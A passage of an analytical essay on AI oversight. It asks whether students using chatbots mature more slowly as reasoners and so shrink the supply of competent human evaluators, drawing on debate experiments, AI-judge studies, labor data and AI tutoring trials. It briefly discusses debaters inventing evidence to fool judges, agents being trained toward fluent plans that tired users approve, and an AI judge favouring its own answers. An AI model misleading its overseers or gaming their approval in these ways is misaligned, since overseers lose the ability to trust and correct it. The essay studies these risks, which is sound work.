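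A stage 7 judge can still be deceived. If Debater A had invented three of the seven studies, its account would still fit the evidence she could see. Reflective judgment might make her more likely to ask where the studies came from, but she would need time and a way to look them up.

### What happened when people judged debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people recruited online. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each participant chose between two statements, one true and one false, then read a debate or questioned a consultant and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each spoke three times in at most 100 words.

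The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably give the wrong answer to a question about 1970s policy toward them. Balancing the groups let the researchers see whether debate corrects mistaken people or misleads people who were right.

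| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate.

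This is encouraging for debate, although 57.6 percent is not much better than chance. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which gives a margin of error of about ten points either way. With groups of this size, chance could explain the difference between the debate and consultancy groups' final scores. Part of the debate group's improvement may also come from its low starting point, since a debate that only made people doubt their first answer would have moved them from 41 percent toward 50. The consultancy group started at 51 percent, so it could not have improved in this way.

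Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell had mentioned, explains why voting helped. If three independent judges are each right 57.6 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 61 percent of the time. If each is right only 41.3 percent of the time, the majority will be right only about 37 percent of the time. The theorem assumes that judges make their mistakes independently. Judges who all defer to the food agency make the same mistake, so adding more of them doesn't help.

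Discussion did not help people either. In the groups that discussed the question, accuracy was 63.0 percent before discussion and 62.2 percent afterward. Among AI judges, discussion sometimes made matters worse. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5 percent of the time, while those in a mistaken minority adopted the right answer only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, with 11.1 percent of the correct minority giving way and 27.8 percent of the mistaken minority correcting themselves. Carro and colleagues did not find this pattern of correct minorities giving way among people.

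The human results count against a strict reading of premise 4. Like most adults in King and Kitchener's studies, these judges were probably well short of reflective thinking, and debate still seems to have helped them. But each question had a known answer, and nobody had trained the debaters to win. An AI that had practiced on thousands of similar judges might have learned what misleads them. The threshold conjecture is about this kind of learning, and the experiment measured only how ordinary people do before it happens.

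### When people expect the AI to be right

The people in these debates did not know which answer the AI favored. A paid evaluator often does, and also knows that the AI is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people in that position. They told participants that an AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and chose questions so that its answers were right three quarters of the time.

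In the first experiment, 192 people answered questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, first alone and then again after talking to the AI. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but the AI alone scored 75 percent, so on average they would have done better by accepting its answer every time.

Someone at stage 2 who trusts the AI as an authority would therefore have done well on this test while approving every wrong answer. A company choosing evaluators needs to know how often they catch the AI's mistakes, not just how often they are right overall.

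Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they moved less toward the AI's answer and did better on the questions the AI got wrong. That result came from an unplanned analysis and needs to be replicated, but it fits the idea that hearing both sides helps people notice errors.

Some participants did catch errors by questioning the AI well. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer even though the AI's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced together the correct answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the AI gave the correct answer in the conversation. They warn that looking for contradictions would not work against an AI that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

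In the second experiment, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, researching each question online for about 20 minutes. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and its reasons, and half also got a list, written by GPT-4, of points worth checking. People with the list got 73 percent of answers correct and people without it got 74 percent, which was not a significant difference. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when the answer was wrong.

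The last finding resembles what King and Kitchener describe at stage 4, where people give evidence for their beliefs but may choose the evidence that fits. But confirmation bias also affects people who reason well, so it can't be used to measure anyone's stage. Neither Recchia and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues measured stage, so their experiments can't show whether more mature judges are more accurate.

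The nearest evidence comes from four reasoning tests that participants took in the first experiment. Accuracy correlated at 0.25 with skill at handling numbers and at 0.15 with skill at judging syllogisms, or about 6 and 2 percent of the variation. Neither skill held up as a predictor in the fuller analyses, and the other two tests showed no significant relationship with accuracy. This is mildly discouraging for premise 4, since one might expect good reasoning of any kind to help. But all four tests have correct answers, and many people who do well on such tests still think that disputed questions are a matter of opinion. Each person's accuracy score was also very imprecise because it was based on only four questions, and this would weaken any correlation.

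### Does knowing the subject matter more?

A company hiring someone to judge answers about surgery would probably prefer a surgeon who reasons at stage 4 to a historian who reasons at stage 7. The surgeon can see at once that an answer names the wrong artery, which the historian could miss even after weighing the arguments thoughtfully.

Some oversight results that seemed to show good judgment may have depended on what participants already knew. Bowman and colleagues found that people working with an AI outperformed both the AI and people working alone, and suggested that skillful questioning was part of the reason. When Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found that on factual questions people did worse if they had more than one exchange with the AI. A simpler explanation is that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the AI's.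 That strategy works only while people know things the AI doesn't, and there are fewer such things as models improve.

In the freelancers' experiment, however, experience in medicine, law or invented languages did not significantly predict who judged best. The researchers recorded experience only as yes or no, so they could have missed real expertise. Irving and Askell also stress that being able to judge a debate is different from having knowledge. They cite evidence that expertise often fails to carry over to other subjects, and that political experts may forecast events worse than non-experts. They hope skill at evaluating arguments carries over better, but treat this as an open question.

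Experts can also disagree about what is good in a field they know well. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53 percent of the time. After discussion, the estimate was 68 percent, counting only strong preferences. Some researchers had misread a proposal, while others disagreed about whether a technique would work.

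Knowledge and maturity probably help with different mistakes. An evaluator needs knowledge to notice a false statement about wages in an answer on immigration policy. But if she is comparing two accurate answers, one about wages and the other about public services, she can't work out how to combine them just by knowing more facts. On such questions a company would want evaluators with both qualities, though knowledge would be much easier to test.

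### Questions that need no human verdict

People don't have to judge every kind of AI output. A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whatever the evaluator thinks about authority or evidence. Software tests show whether a program gives the right output on particular inputs. As AI companies move more of their training to tasks with automatic checks, they need fewer human verdicts.

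This narrows premise 4 but does not refute it, because the premise concerns disputed questions. These tasks are well-structured, which is why a machine can check them and why the reflective judgment interview leaves such problems out. People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they wanted to prove, or whether the software tests cover the cases that matter.

Some safety research can be automated in the same way. Anthropic had AI agents work on failures such as hallucination and privacy violations in small models. Benchmarks scored their progress using fixed rules or an AI grader, so no person had to assess each attempt. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, frmsaul (2026) argues for handing over as many of these "number-go-up tasks" as possible. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising and why, and judge whether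 a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. These questions are disputed, so automation could increase the share of human researchers' work for which reflective judgment might matter.

### Could AI judges take over?

If AI systems can judge disputed questions as well as people, companies won't need mature human evaluators even for those. AI judges are cheaper and often know more. In Carro and colleagues' study, the leading models, when not instructed to hold a particular belief, were correct 85 to 93 percent of the time before the debates and 79 to 96 percent after, compared with 57.6 percent for people after the debates. The models' lead probably reflects facts they learned in training more than skill at weighing a debate. Debate did not consistently improve the models' accuracy. GPT-5.2 rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop just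 short of statistical significance.

Elasky and colleagues found a clearer benefit on code and logic problems. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a weaker model judged it. In the debate version, another copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and said whether it agreed with the solution and why. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange.

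Debate seemed to help only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the judge treated the critique as testimony and summarized it. This resembles how a stage 2 person treats an expert's statement, though only in behavior. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a general rule, and the result may not apply to questions that, unlike code and logic problems, have no right answers.

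AI judges also do well in some studies of less clear-cut questions. *InsightPro* (2026) compared ratings of 72 research ideas by three experts and several AI models. GPT-6 Astra's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.59, about as closely as the experts' ratings correlated with each other (0.57). *IdeaScientist* (2026) found similar correlations for 50 research proposals, with 0.51 to 0.59 for the three best AI judges and 0.56 between two experts. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models and human experts choose experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human experts' results with less than half the computing power.

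*TASTE* gives less reason for confidence. After the discussions, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which researchers had strong preferences and gave clearly different scores. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and almost all the others were within the range that guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

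The test used only 92 pairs, so each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. Fable 5 reached 69 percent on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. One reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that the test was unfair to both sides, because the researchers seemed to spend only about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 reasoned only briefly and could not search the web.

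AI judges also did poorly in other comparisons with experts. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used 25,139 expert ratings and found that AI judges scored only 0.53 to 0.61 when they compared two hypotheses directly. Their preferences changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges mostly agreed with medical specialists about which tool gave the best answers but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 favored its own answers so strongly that its rankings correlated negatively with the specialists', at −0.2. Pooling the verdicts of several models did not solve the problem.

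The results may differ because the tasks differ. The ideas in *InsightPro* came from six systems, some presumably much better than others, whereas a single model wrote all the proposals in *TASTE*. An AI judge may be able to tell a good system from a poor one but not choose between two competent proposals. Choosing between competent proposals is closer to the task that evaluators will face as AI improves.

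All these comparisons use human opinion as the standard, so an AI judge that was better than the experts would score lower when it disagreed with them. Without such a standard, though, a company would have little evidence that its AI judges could be trusted on disputed questions. Even if AI judges gave nearly all the verdicts, people would still have to supply the verdicts used to test them. A smaller group could do that work, but each mistake they made would affect far more training than an evaluator's mistake does now.

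## Could a stall shrink the supply of competent evaluators?

Even if disputed questions need mature judges, a slowdown among today's students won't harm AI oversight until it reduces the number of such judges. New graduates and older people who mature at work add to that number each year. Retirement reduces it, and so does deskilling, because someone who can no longer do a job unaided may miss an AI's mistakes even if her view of knowledge hasn't changed.

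stock next year = stock this year + newly mature evaluators − retirements − people who deskill

A stall affects only the newly mature evaluators, so its effect on the total builds up slowly.

### Why a shortage would come late

If students' maturation slows at 17, the effect on AI oversight wouldn't show that year, because 17-year-olds don't do work like auditing medical AI. In most professions, it would show when they are about 30, after they have finished their education and worked for several years. Even students who were 17 when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 won't reach that age until about 2035, and those who are 17 in 2026 will reach it in 2039.

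One year's recruits also make little difference to the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 1,000 evaluators who each work for 40 years, so 25 join and 25 retire every year. At first, 40 percent of the evaluators are mature, but then a stall cuts the mature share of new recruits to 20 percent. Separately, suppose that relying on AI makes 2 percent of the mature evaluators lose their competence each year. The table shows what share of the 1,000 would be both mature and competent.

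| Years after the change | Stall only | Deskilling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 35% | 34% | 29% |
| 20 | 30% | 30% | 22% |
| 40 | 20% | 28% | 14% |

For the first 20 years, mild deskilling does as much damage as a severe stall, because it affects all evaluators at once, whereas the stall affects only recruits. A stall would also be slow to repair. If universities ended it after 20 years, the share in the "stall only" column would stay at 30 percent for another 20, because the new recruits would be replacing equally mature evaluators from before the stall, while the stalled evaluators remained at work.

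These results depend heavily on how long evaluators stay in the job. If they stayed for only five years, the share would fall to 20 percent within five years of the first stalled recruits arriving. Online raters can also start at 22, which would shorten the delay between the stall and its effects. An AI company's pool of raters could therefore change by the early 2030s. By contrast, most of the senior doctors who audit a hospital's AI in the 2040s will have left school before ChatGPT existed.

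The table also assumes that stalled people never catch up, which is probably too pessimistic. Baxter Magolda's participants were still maturing after they left college. If a stall delayed someone's maturity from age 30 to 33 and she worked until 65, she would provide 32 years of mature judgment instead of 35, about 9 percent less. A large shortage would require many people to stay behind permanently, and nobody knows whether they would.

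### What a smaller share would do to verdicts

Suppose that mature judges are right about disputed questions 75 percent of the time and everyone else 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. These figures are invented too. If *m* is the mature share, then

average accuracy = 0.75*m* + 0.5(1 − *m*)

When *m* falls from 40 to 20 percent, average accuracy falls from 60 to 55 percent. In debate training with a single judge, that would halve the average reward for honesty, from 0.2 to 0.1.

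A company might instead ask five judges, chosen at random, and go with the majority. If each is right with probability *p* and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

This gives about 68 percent when *p* is 0.60 and 59 percent when it is 0.55. Voting makes the verdicts more accurate in both cases, but it widens the gap between them from five points to nine. To get back to 68 percent, the company would have to ask 21 judges instead of five.

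Assuming that judges make independent mistakes is optimistic. Suppose the immature judges all side with whichever answer cites the more impressive authority, and that this answer is right half the time. Each immature judge is still right 50 percent of the time, but they are all wrong on the same questions. When 40 percent of judges are mature, a majority of five is then right only 58 percent of the time, slightly less often than a single judge. When 20 percent are mature, it is right 51 percent of the time. On the questions where the more impressive authority is wrong, this drop in the share of mature judges cuts the majority's accuracy from 16 percent to 3 percent, and adding more judges would lower it further.

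Careful selection would help, but how much depends on the test. Suppose a company uses a test that 80 percent of mature applicants and 30 percent of the others pass.

| How the company finds judges | One judge, 40% mature | One judge, 20% mature | Majority of five, 40% mature | Majority of five, 20% mature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, independent mistakes | 60% | 55% | 68% | 59% |
| At random, shared mistakes | 60% | 55% | 58% | 51% |
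| Imperfect test, independent mistakes | 66% | 60% | 78% | 68% |
| Perfect test, independent mistakes | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

The imperfect test raises accuracy, but the decline still affects the company. As mature applicants become scarcer, the proportion of immature people among those who pass rises from 36 to 60 percent. A perfect test would remove the problem if enough mature people applied.

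These results all depend on an assumed 25-point gap in accuracy between mature judges and the rest, which nobody has measured. If mature judges were right only 55 percent of the time, average accuracy would fall from 52 to 51 percent, a drop few companies would notice.

### From control rooms to AI agents

Worries about the supply of overseers predate chatbots. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and people stepped in when something went wrong. To deal with an unusual fault, an operator needs to know how the plant behaves, and Bainbridge argued that people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works. Operators who learned the theory in a classroom without practice would probably not understand or remember much of it.

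The first people to monitor automated plants had previously run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were relying on skills that "later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". For years there could seem to be enough competent operators, because those still working had trained under the old conditions. However, she gave no figures, and the later operators would lack knowledge of a particular plant, which is closer to never-skilling (never acquiring a skill) than to a stall in how people view knowledge.

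*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, applies similar reasoning to office work. It points out that people in many fields become experts by repeating narrow tasks, which companies are likely to hand to AI first. Junior staff would then miss the experience that builds strategic judgment, leaving the future workforce less ready to oversee AI. This resembles premise 2, except that the formative experiences come from a first job instead of a university course. The paper presents this as a risk and offers no data on whether juniors' judgment has suffered.

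Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop that could make a shortage worse, though they have not observed it. Developers may treat a user's approval of an agent's plan as a sign that the plan was good. If tired or inattentive users approve whatever reads fluently, training will favor agents that produce confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, and the next users will find it harder to spot problems. An alert evaluator who approves a plan because it sounds authoritative would have the same effect on training. The accuracy figures above don't include this effect because they were calculated as if the AI stayed the same while its judges changed.

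They also discuss the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines, and reply that the agents are improving too fast for that. Adaptation would be even harder if the problem were a slow change in the stock of evaluators, because about a dozen more cohorts would pass through school before anyone noticed that the first affected cohort had produced too few competent evaluators by age thirty.

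### Are juniors losing their first jobs?

Much of the growth that future overseers need may come after college, in their first jobs. A 23-year-old analyst may have to defend a recommendation to a manager who disagrees, perhaps for the first time with something at stake. If companies stop hiring entry-level analysts, people could miss that experience even if they never used AI as students.

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* in November 2026 with RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would have predicted, according to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million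 jobs. The researchers think the gap comes from companies not hiring rather than from layoffs.

The figures for entry-level jobs are much less dramatic. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average for 2021 to 2026. An 8 percent fall would, for example, reduce a 20 percent share to 18.4 percent. In the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed.

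This difference between industries is some evidence that AI is involved, but the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the missing employment. Technology companies, for instance, could be both heavy users of AI and unusually sensitive to interest rates. Entry-level technology hiring in New York City has "plummeted", according to the Center for Urban Future's *Strengthening NYC’s Entry-Level Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026), but this fall, in one industry and one city, could have the same mix of causes.

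Employers may also be changing what they want from beginners. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'* that the consulting firm PwC found entry-level work turning into jobs that young workers can't get. If employers expect good judgment on the first day, people who would have developed it during their first two years at work find it harder to get a first job.

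In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compared US survey data for June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers and found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment. It also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate still did not increase significantly in 2026.

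Both findings could be true. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a restaurant is employed, so she would not show up in Fairlie and Wu's results, though she might be someone white-collar employers did not hire. She may also be learning to handle disagreement in the restaurant. Nobody has shown that entry-level office work makes people epistemically mature, and much of it is routine, such as formatting slides. The hiring evidence therefore suggests that one possible route to maturity may be narrowing, but it can't show whether students who use AI mature more slowly.

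### Companies can pick the best

A small fall in graduates' average competence can greatly reduce the number who are highly competent. This weakens what is probably the best reason to doubt that a stall would cause a shortage, which is that a company that needs 300 evaluators doesn't have to hire average graduates.

College seniors interviewed before AI averaged 4.0 on King and Kitchener's scale. If their scores followed a bell curve with the spread found in one of the interview studies, about 37,000 seniors in every million would score above stage 5. If AI halved the usual growth during college, the average would fall to 3.8 and the number above stage 5 to about 16,000. A drop of a fifth of a stage in the average would therefore remove more than half of the best candidates for evaluators.

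Even so, 16,000 people are plenty for a company that needs 300, as long as it can identify them and they want the job, though courts, hospitals and universities will want them too. The calculation also assumes that everyone stalls equally. The strongest students may argue with a chatbot instead of copying from it, in which case the top of the distribution would hardly change. But if they have the most growth to lose, the top could shrink by more than calculated.

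Selecting evaluators is much harder when they also have to be specialists. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of radiation oncologists in the United States at about 5,000, for a population of 330 million. A hospital that needs one to check an AI's treatment plans can't reject most applicants for reasoning at stage 4.

### Older experts will still be there

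Today's experienced professionals learned their work without chatbots, and many of them will be around for another 20 or 30 years. In the invented example, the stall takes so long to matter because of them. The objection holds only if they keep their competence, which deskilling could erode.

Ehsan and colleagues spent a year studying how cancer specialists used an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans. The 42 participants included doctors, medical physicists and hospital administrators. Planning became 15 percent faster, and the usual measures of quality improved. But after some months, one experienced specialist told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Others accepted suggestions they could not explain.

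The researchers conclude that the clinicians' manual skills deteriorated. Their evidence comes from interviews, workshops and sessions in which participants thought aloud, so it is better evidence of what the clinicians noticed and feared than of how much skill they lost. The colonoscopy studies measured unaided performance, but their results conflicted on whether experienced doctors got worse.

A doctor's habit of approving treatment plans too quickly is easier to fix than a stall, since she could slow down or go back to planning some treatments herself. Older experts therefore protect against a shortage, although hospitals and companies could lose that protection by letting the experts' skills decay.

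### Will AI get there first?

AI might become good enough to make the question irrelevant before any stalled cohort reaches 30. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also saw about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

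If Patel is right, the people who were 17 when ChatGPT came out will be about 25 when AI catches up with the experts. Some of them will have worked as raters by then, but hardly any will be senior professionals. The people who will oversee AI in the years that matter most are already adults, and the main danger to their judgment will be deskilling.

Erdil's median forecast for full automation, 2040, leaves only a little more time. About five affected cohorts would reach 30 between 2035 and 2040. In the invented example with 40-year careers, they would lower the mature share of evaluators from 40 to 37.5 percent. So even on the slower of these two forecasts, a stall would barely change the supply of senior experts before full automation. It could still change a pool of young raters who stay for a few years, and it would have wider effects if automation came well after 2040, which is possible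 because 2040 is only the median.

These dates are about what AI can do, and a very capable AI may still be untrustworthy, so companies might want human checks more than ever. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that people install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. If human judgment was not good enough for the job, she argued, the operator has been given an impossible task, with no way to tell which of the computer's decisions to accept. If she is right, even the most mature evaluators will struggle once AI has far surpassed them, unless debate or another method of scalable oversight works. Slower maturation would matter most before then, while people who are good at weighing arguments can still follow them.

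### How many evaluators will anyone need?

If AI judges take over most routine verdicts, a few hundred people might be enough to test them. The number needed also depends on the span of control, management researchers' term for how many workers one manager can effectively supervise. Tomašev and colleagues think it is crucial to find out how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without getting too tired or making too many mistakes, and they expect the answer to vary with the field and the stakes. A million agents would need 1,000 overseers if each could handle 1,000 agents. If each could handle only ten, they would need 100,000, and it would be harder to fill that many positions with only the best people.

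European law may keep the number of human overseers high. As Gaube and colleagues note, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, which include many tools used in hiring, lending and medicine. Article 26 requires organizations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On either timetable, most of the first overseers will have left school before ChatGPT existed.

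The Act doesn't define competence in terms of how a person reasons, and Gaube and colleagues list who is qualified to oversee AI as an open question. An employer could perhaps meet the requirement with a short course on how a system works and when it tends to fail. Such a course would help an overseer notice a malfunction, but it would do little to help someone who thinks fairness is just a matter of opinion decide whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly. Every bank and hospital that uses a high-risk system will need its own overseers, and most will have to choose them from their existing staff.

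## What could keep people maturing while they use AI?

Hospitals and banks that choose AI overseers from their existing staff would have an easier job if those people had matured normally as students. Preventing a stall would require preserving the experiences that probably drive growth, such as meeting experts who disagree, defending a conclusion and hearing what is wrong with one's reasoning.

Researchers have tested several possible remedies, but they have nearly always measured test scores or correct decisions. In 2009, Zeidler and colleagues did measure reflective judgment when they taught science through disputed questions, but this was long before students had chatbots. Nobody has shown that any remedy prevents a stall in people who use AI. Existing trials can show at most whether a remedy gets people to do more of the thinking, and what its drawbacks are.

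### Designing the chatbot

The simplest design makes people try before they get help. A chatbot could refuse to discuss rent control until the student has written down what she thinks and why, so that she at least has a view to defend. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, report that earlier designs of this kind made people much less likely to follow wrong AI advice. But people generally disliked getting the AI's help after they had decided.

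Making people wait for AI help can also reduce what they learn. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students material to study for an exam, with a reward for doing well. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor throughout, and some had to read alone first. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who had it throughout did significantly better than those who had to wait. But reading alone is different from committing to a view, so the result is stronger evidence against delaying help in general than against asking students for their opinion first.

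Another design gives hints and withholds the answer, which largely avoided the harm in Bastani and colleagues' trial. Students can still click through hints without thinking, so in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) combined hints with a requirement to get three questions in a row right before moving on. More than 6,000 Tennessee middle school students practiced math for a class period, either with an AI tutor that avoided direct answers or with the same software without AI. The requirement applied to some students in each group. Even if they got the tutor to give them one answer, they still had to solve the next question.

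The rule alone made students practice more but did not clearly raise their scores a week later. Among students who had to follow it, those with the AI scored about 3 percentage points higher on a question like the ones in their first exercise. That difference was only marginally significant, and the students with the AI did no better on a topic they had not practiced. The tutor also slowed students down by more than a minute and a half per question.

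Such a rule would be hard to apply to disputed questions, which have no correct answer to give three times in a row. A chatbot could require the student to answer an objection before it continued, but it would have to judge whether her reply was good enough. She might then learn only what the chatbot accepts, much as some of Perry's students learned what their teachers wanted.

Contrastive explanations require less of the user. Suppose an AI recommends swimming to someone with bad knees who wants to lose weight. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favor of swimming. To give a contrastive one, the AI predicts that most people would have chosen running, and explains only that swimming is better than running because it spares the knees. The idea is that people learn more from an explanation that addresses the mistake they were about to make.

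Buçinca and colleagues tested explanations of how an AI's choice differs from the one a person would probably make. In their study, 628 people had to recommend exercises, while one model chose the best answer and a second predicted what an average person would choose. People who saw these explanations improved their own unaided decisions significantly more than people who saw ordinary ones, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. Predicting people's likely choices seemed to matter, since people learned less from contrasts with a random alternative, though this difference was only marginally significant. Another group had to choose first and then saw a contrast with their actual choice. They learned about as much but felt less competent and less in control.

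The experiment measured only short-term learning, on a task whose answers the researchers could score as better or worse. For the student writing about rent control, a contrastive explanation might begin with her likely assumption, that economists haven't found the answer yet, then explain why two good studies can still disagree. That would give her something like feedback on her own reasoning. But she would not have to defend anything, and if the AI had guessed her assumption wrongly, the feedback would not apply to her.

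A chatbot could also give two or three opposed answers, each with its best arguments, and let the user decide. This shows where informed people disagree, which a single answer can hide. Recchia and colleagues found signs that people who read arguments for both sides noticed more of an AI's errors, but they did not test whether those people later reasoned better on their own. Students may also conclude that everything is a matter of opinion, as Klopp and colleagues suspect beginners in their study did after reading why experts disagree. On questions where nearly all the evidence favors one side, presenting two equally polished cases would mislead people.

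### Why three trials of AI tutors disagree

Three large randomized trials reported in 2026 seem to conflict about whether AI tutors help.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Struggling math students in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Who decided when to use the AI | The teacher | The student, during required practice | The student |
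| What the AI mostly gave | Questions and hints | Questions and hints | Direct instruction |
| Actual use | 69% reached the 12 hours requested | The median student messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 on a math test | +0.06 to +0.08 per year on a math test | −0.37 on final grades |

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the Sierra Leone trial. Teachers trained for a day and then used Gemini in half of their math lessons. In each of these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, had students work in pairs with the AI, led a class discussion and summed up. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76 percent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2 percent. The average gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

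The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of working in pairs and discussing the results. Google was also testing its own product, although an outside firm wrote and ran the exams. Students who were already good at math gained the most. This widens gaps between students, but a similar pattern in reflective judgment would increase the supply of highly capable evaluators.

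During daily remedial sessions in Tennessee, students used the online practice site Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which does not give answers. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) estimate in *One Click Away* that a full year of participation raised scores by 0.14 standard deviations, for about $15 per student. Khan Academy practice without AI produces similar gains, so the tutor may have added nothing. Students had little chance to benefit from it, because the median student messaged it in only about a sixth of the sessions that included a mistake. Only 14.5 percent of students' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers to the tutor's questions, clicks on suggested prompts and replies such as "idk".

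The university trial is the hardest to interpret. For *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the University of Maryland randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add an AI assistant to their courses. Among sections of the same course, those with the assistant had lower final grades, and their students took part much less in online course activities (by 0.90 standard deviations). Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with the assistant, but this difference was not statistically significant.

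If only the 15 percent of students who used the assistant lost anything, each would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations on average to produce the overall loss of 0.37, which is not believable. The education researcher Brendan Bartanen makes a similar objection in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), arguing that such a large effect is implausible on its face when so few students used the tool. There were also so few instructors that chance differences in how they taught or graded could explain much of the result, and Bartanen points out that only two of them had the assistant in its tutoring mode at the end of the term. Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that 74 percent of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, while fewer than 1 percent asked for feedback on the student's own work.

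The trials disagree less than they seem to, because only the Sierra Leone trial had most students spending much time being tutored by AI. The trials also differed in students' age, subject and country, so the teacher's role is a plausible but unproven explanation for the better result in Sierra Leone. University students can also gain when instructors plan how to use the AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations on assessments where students could not use AI, mostly supervised paper exams.

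None of these trials shows that anyone's epistemic assumptions matured faster. A class could adapt the Sierra Leone lesson plan to a disputed question, with pairs of students arguing against the AI and then against each other, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### What teachers can change

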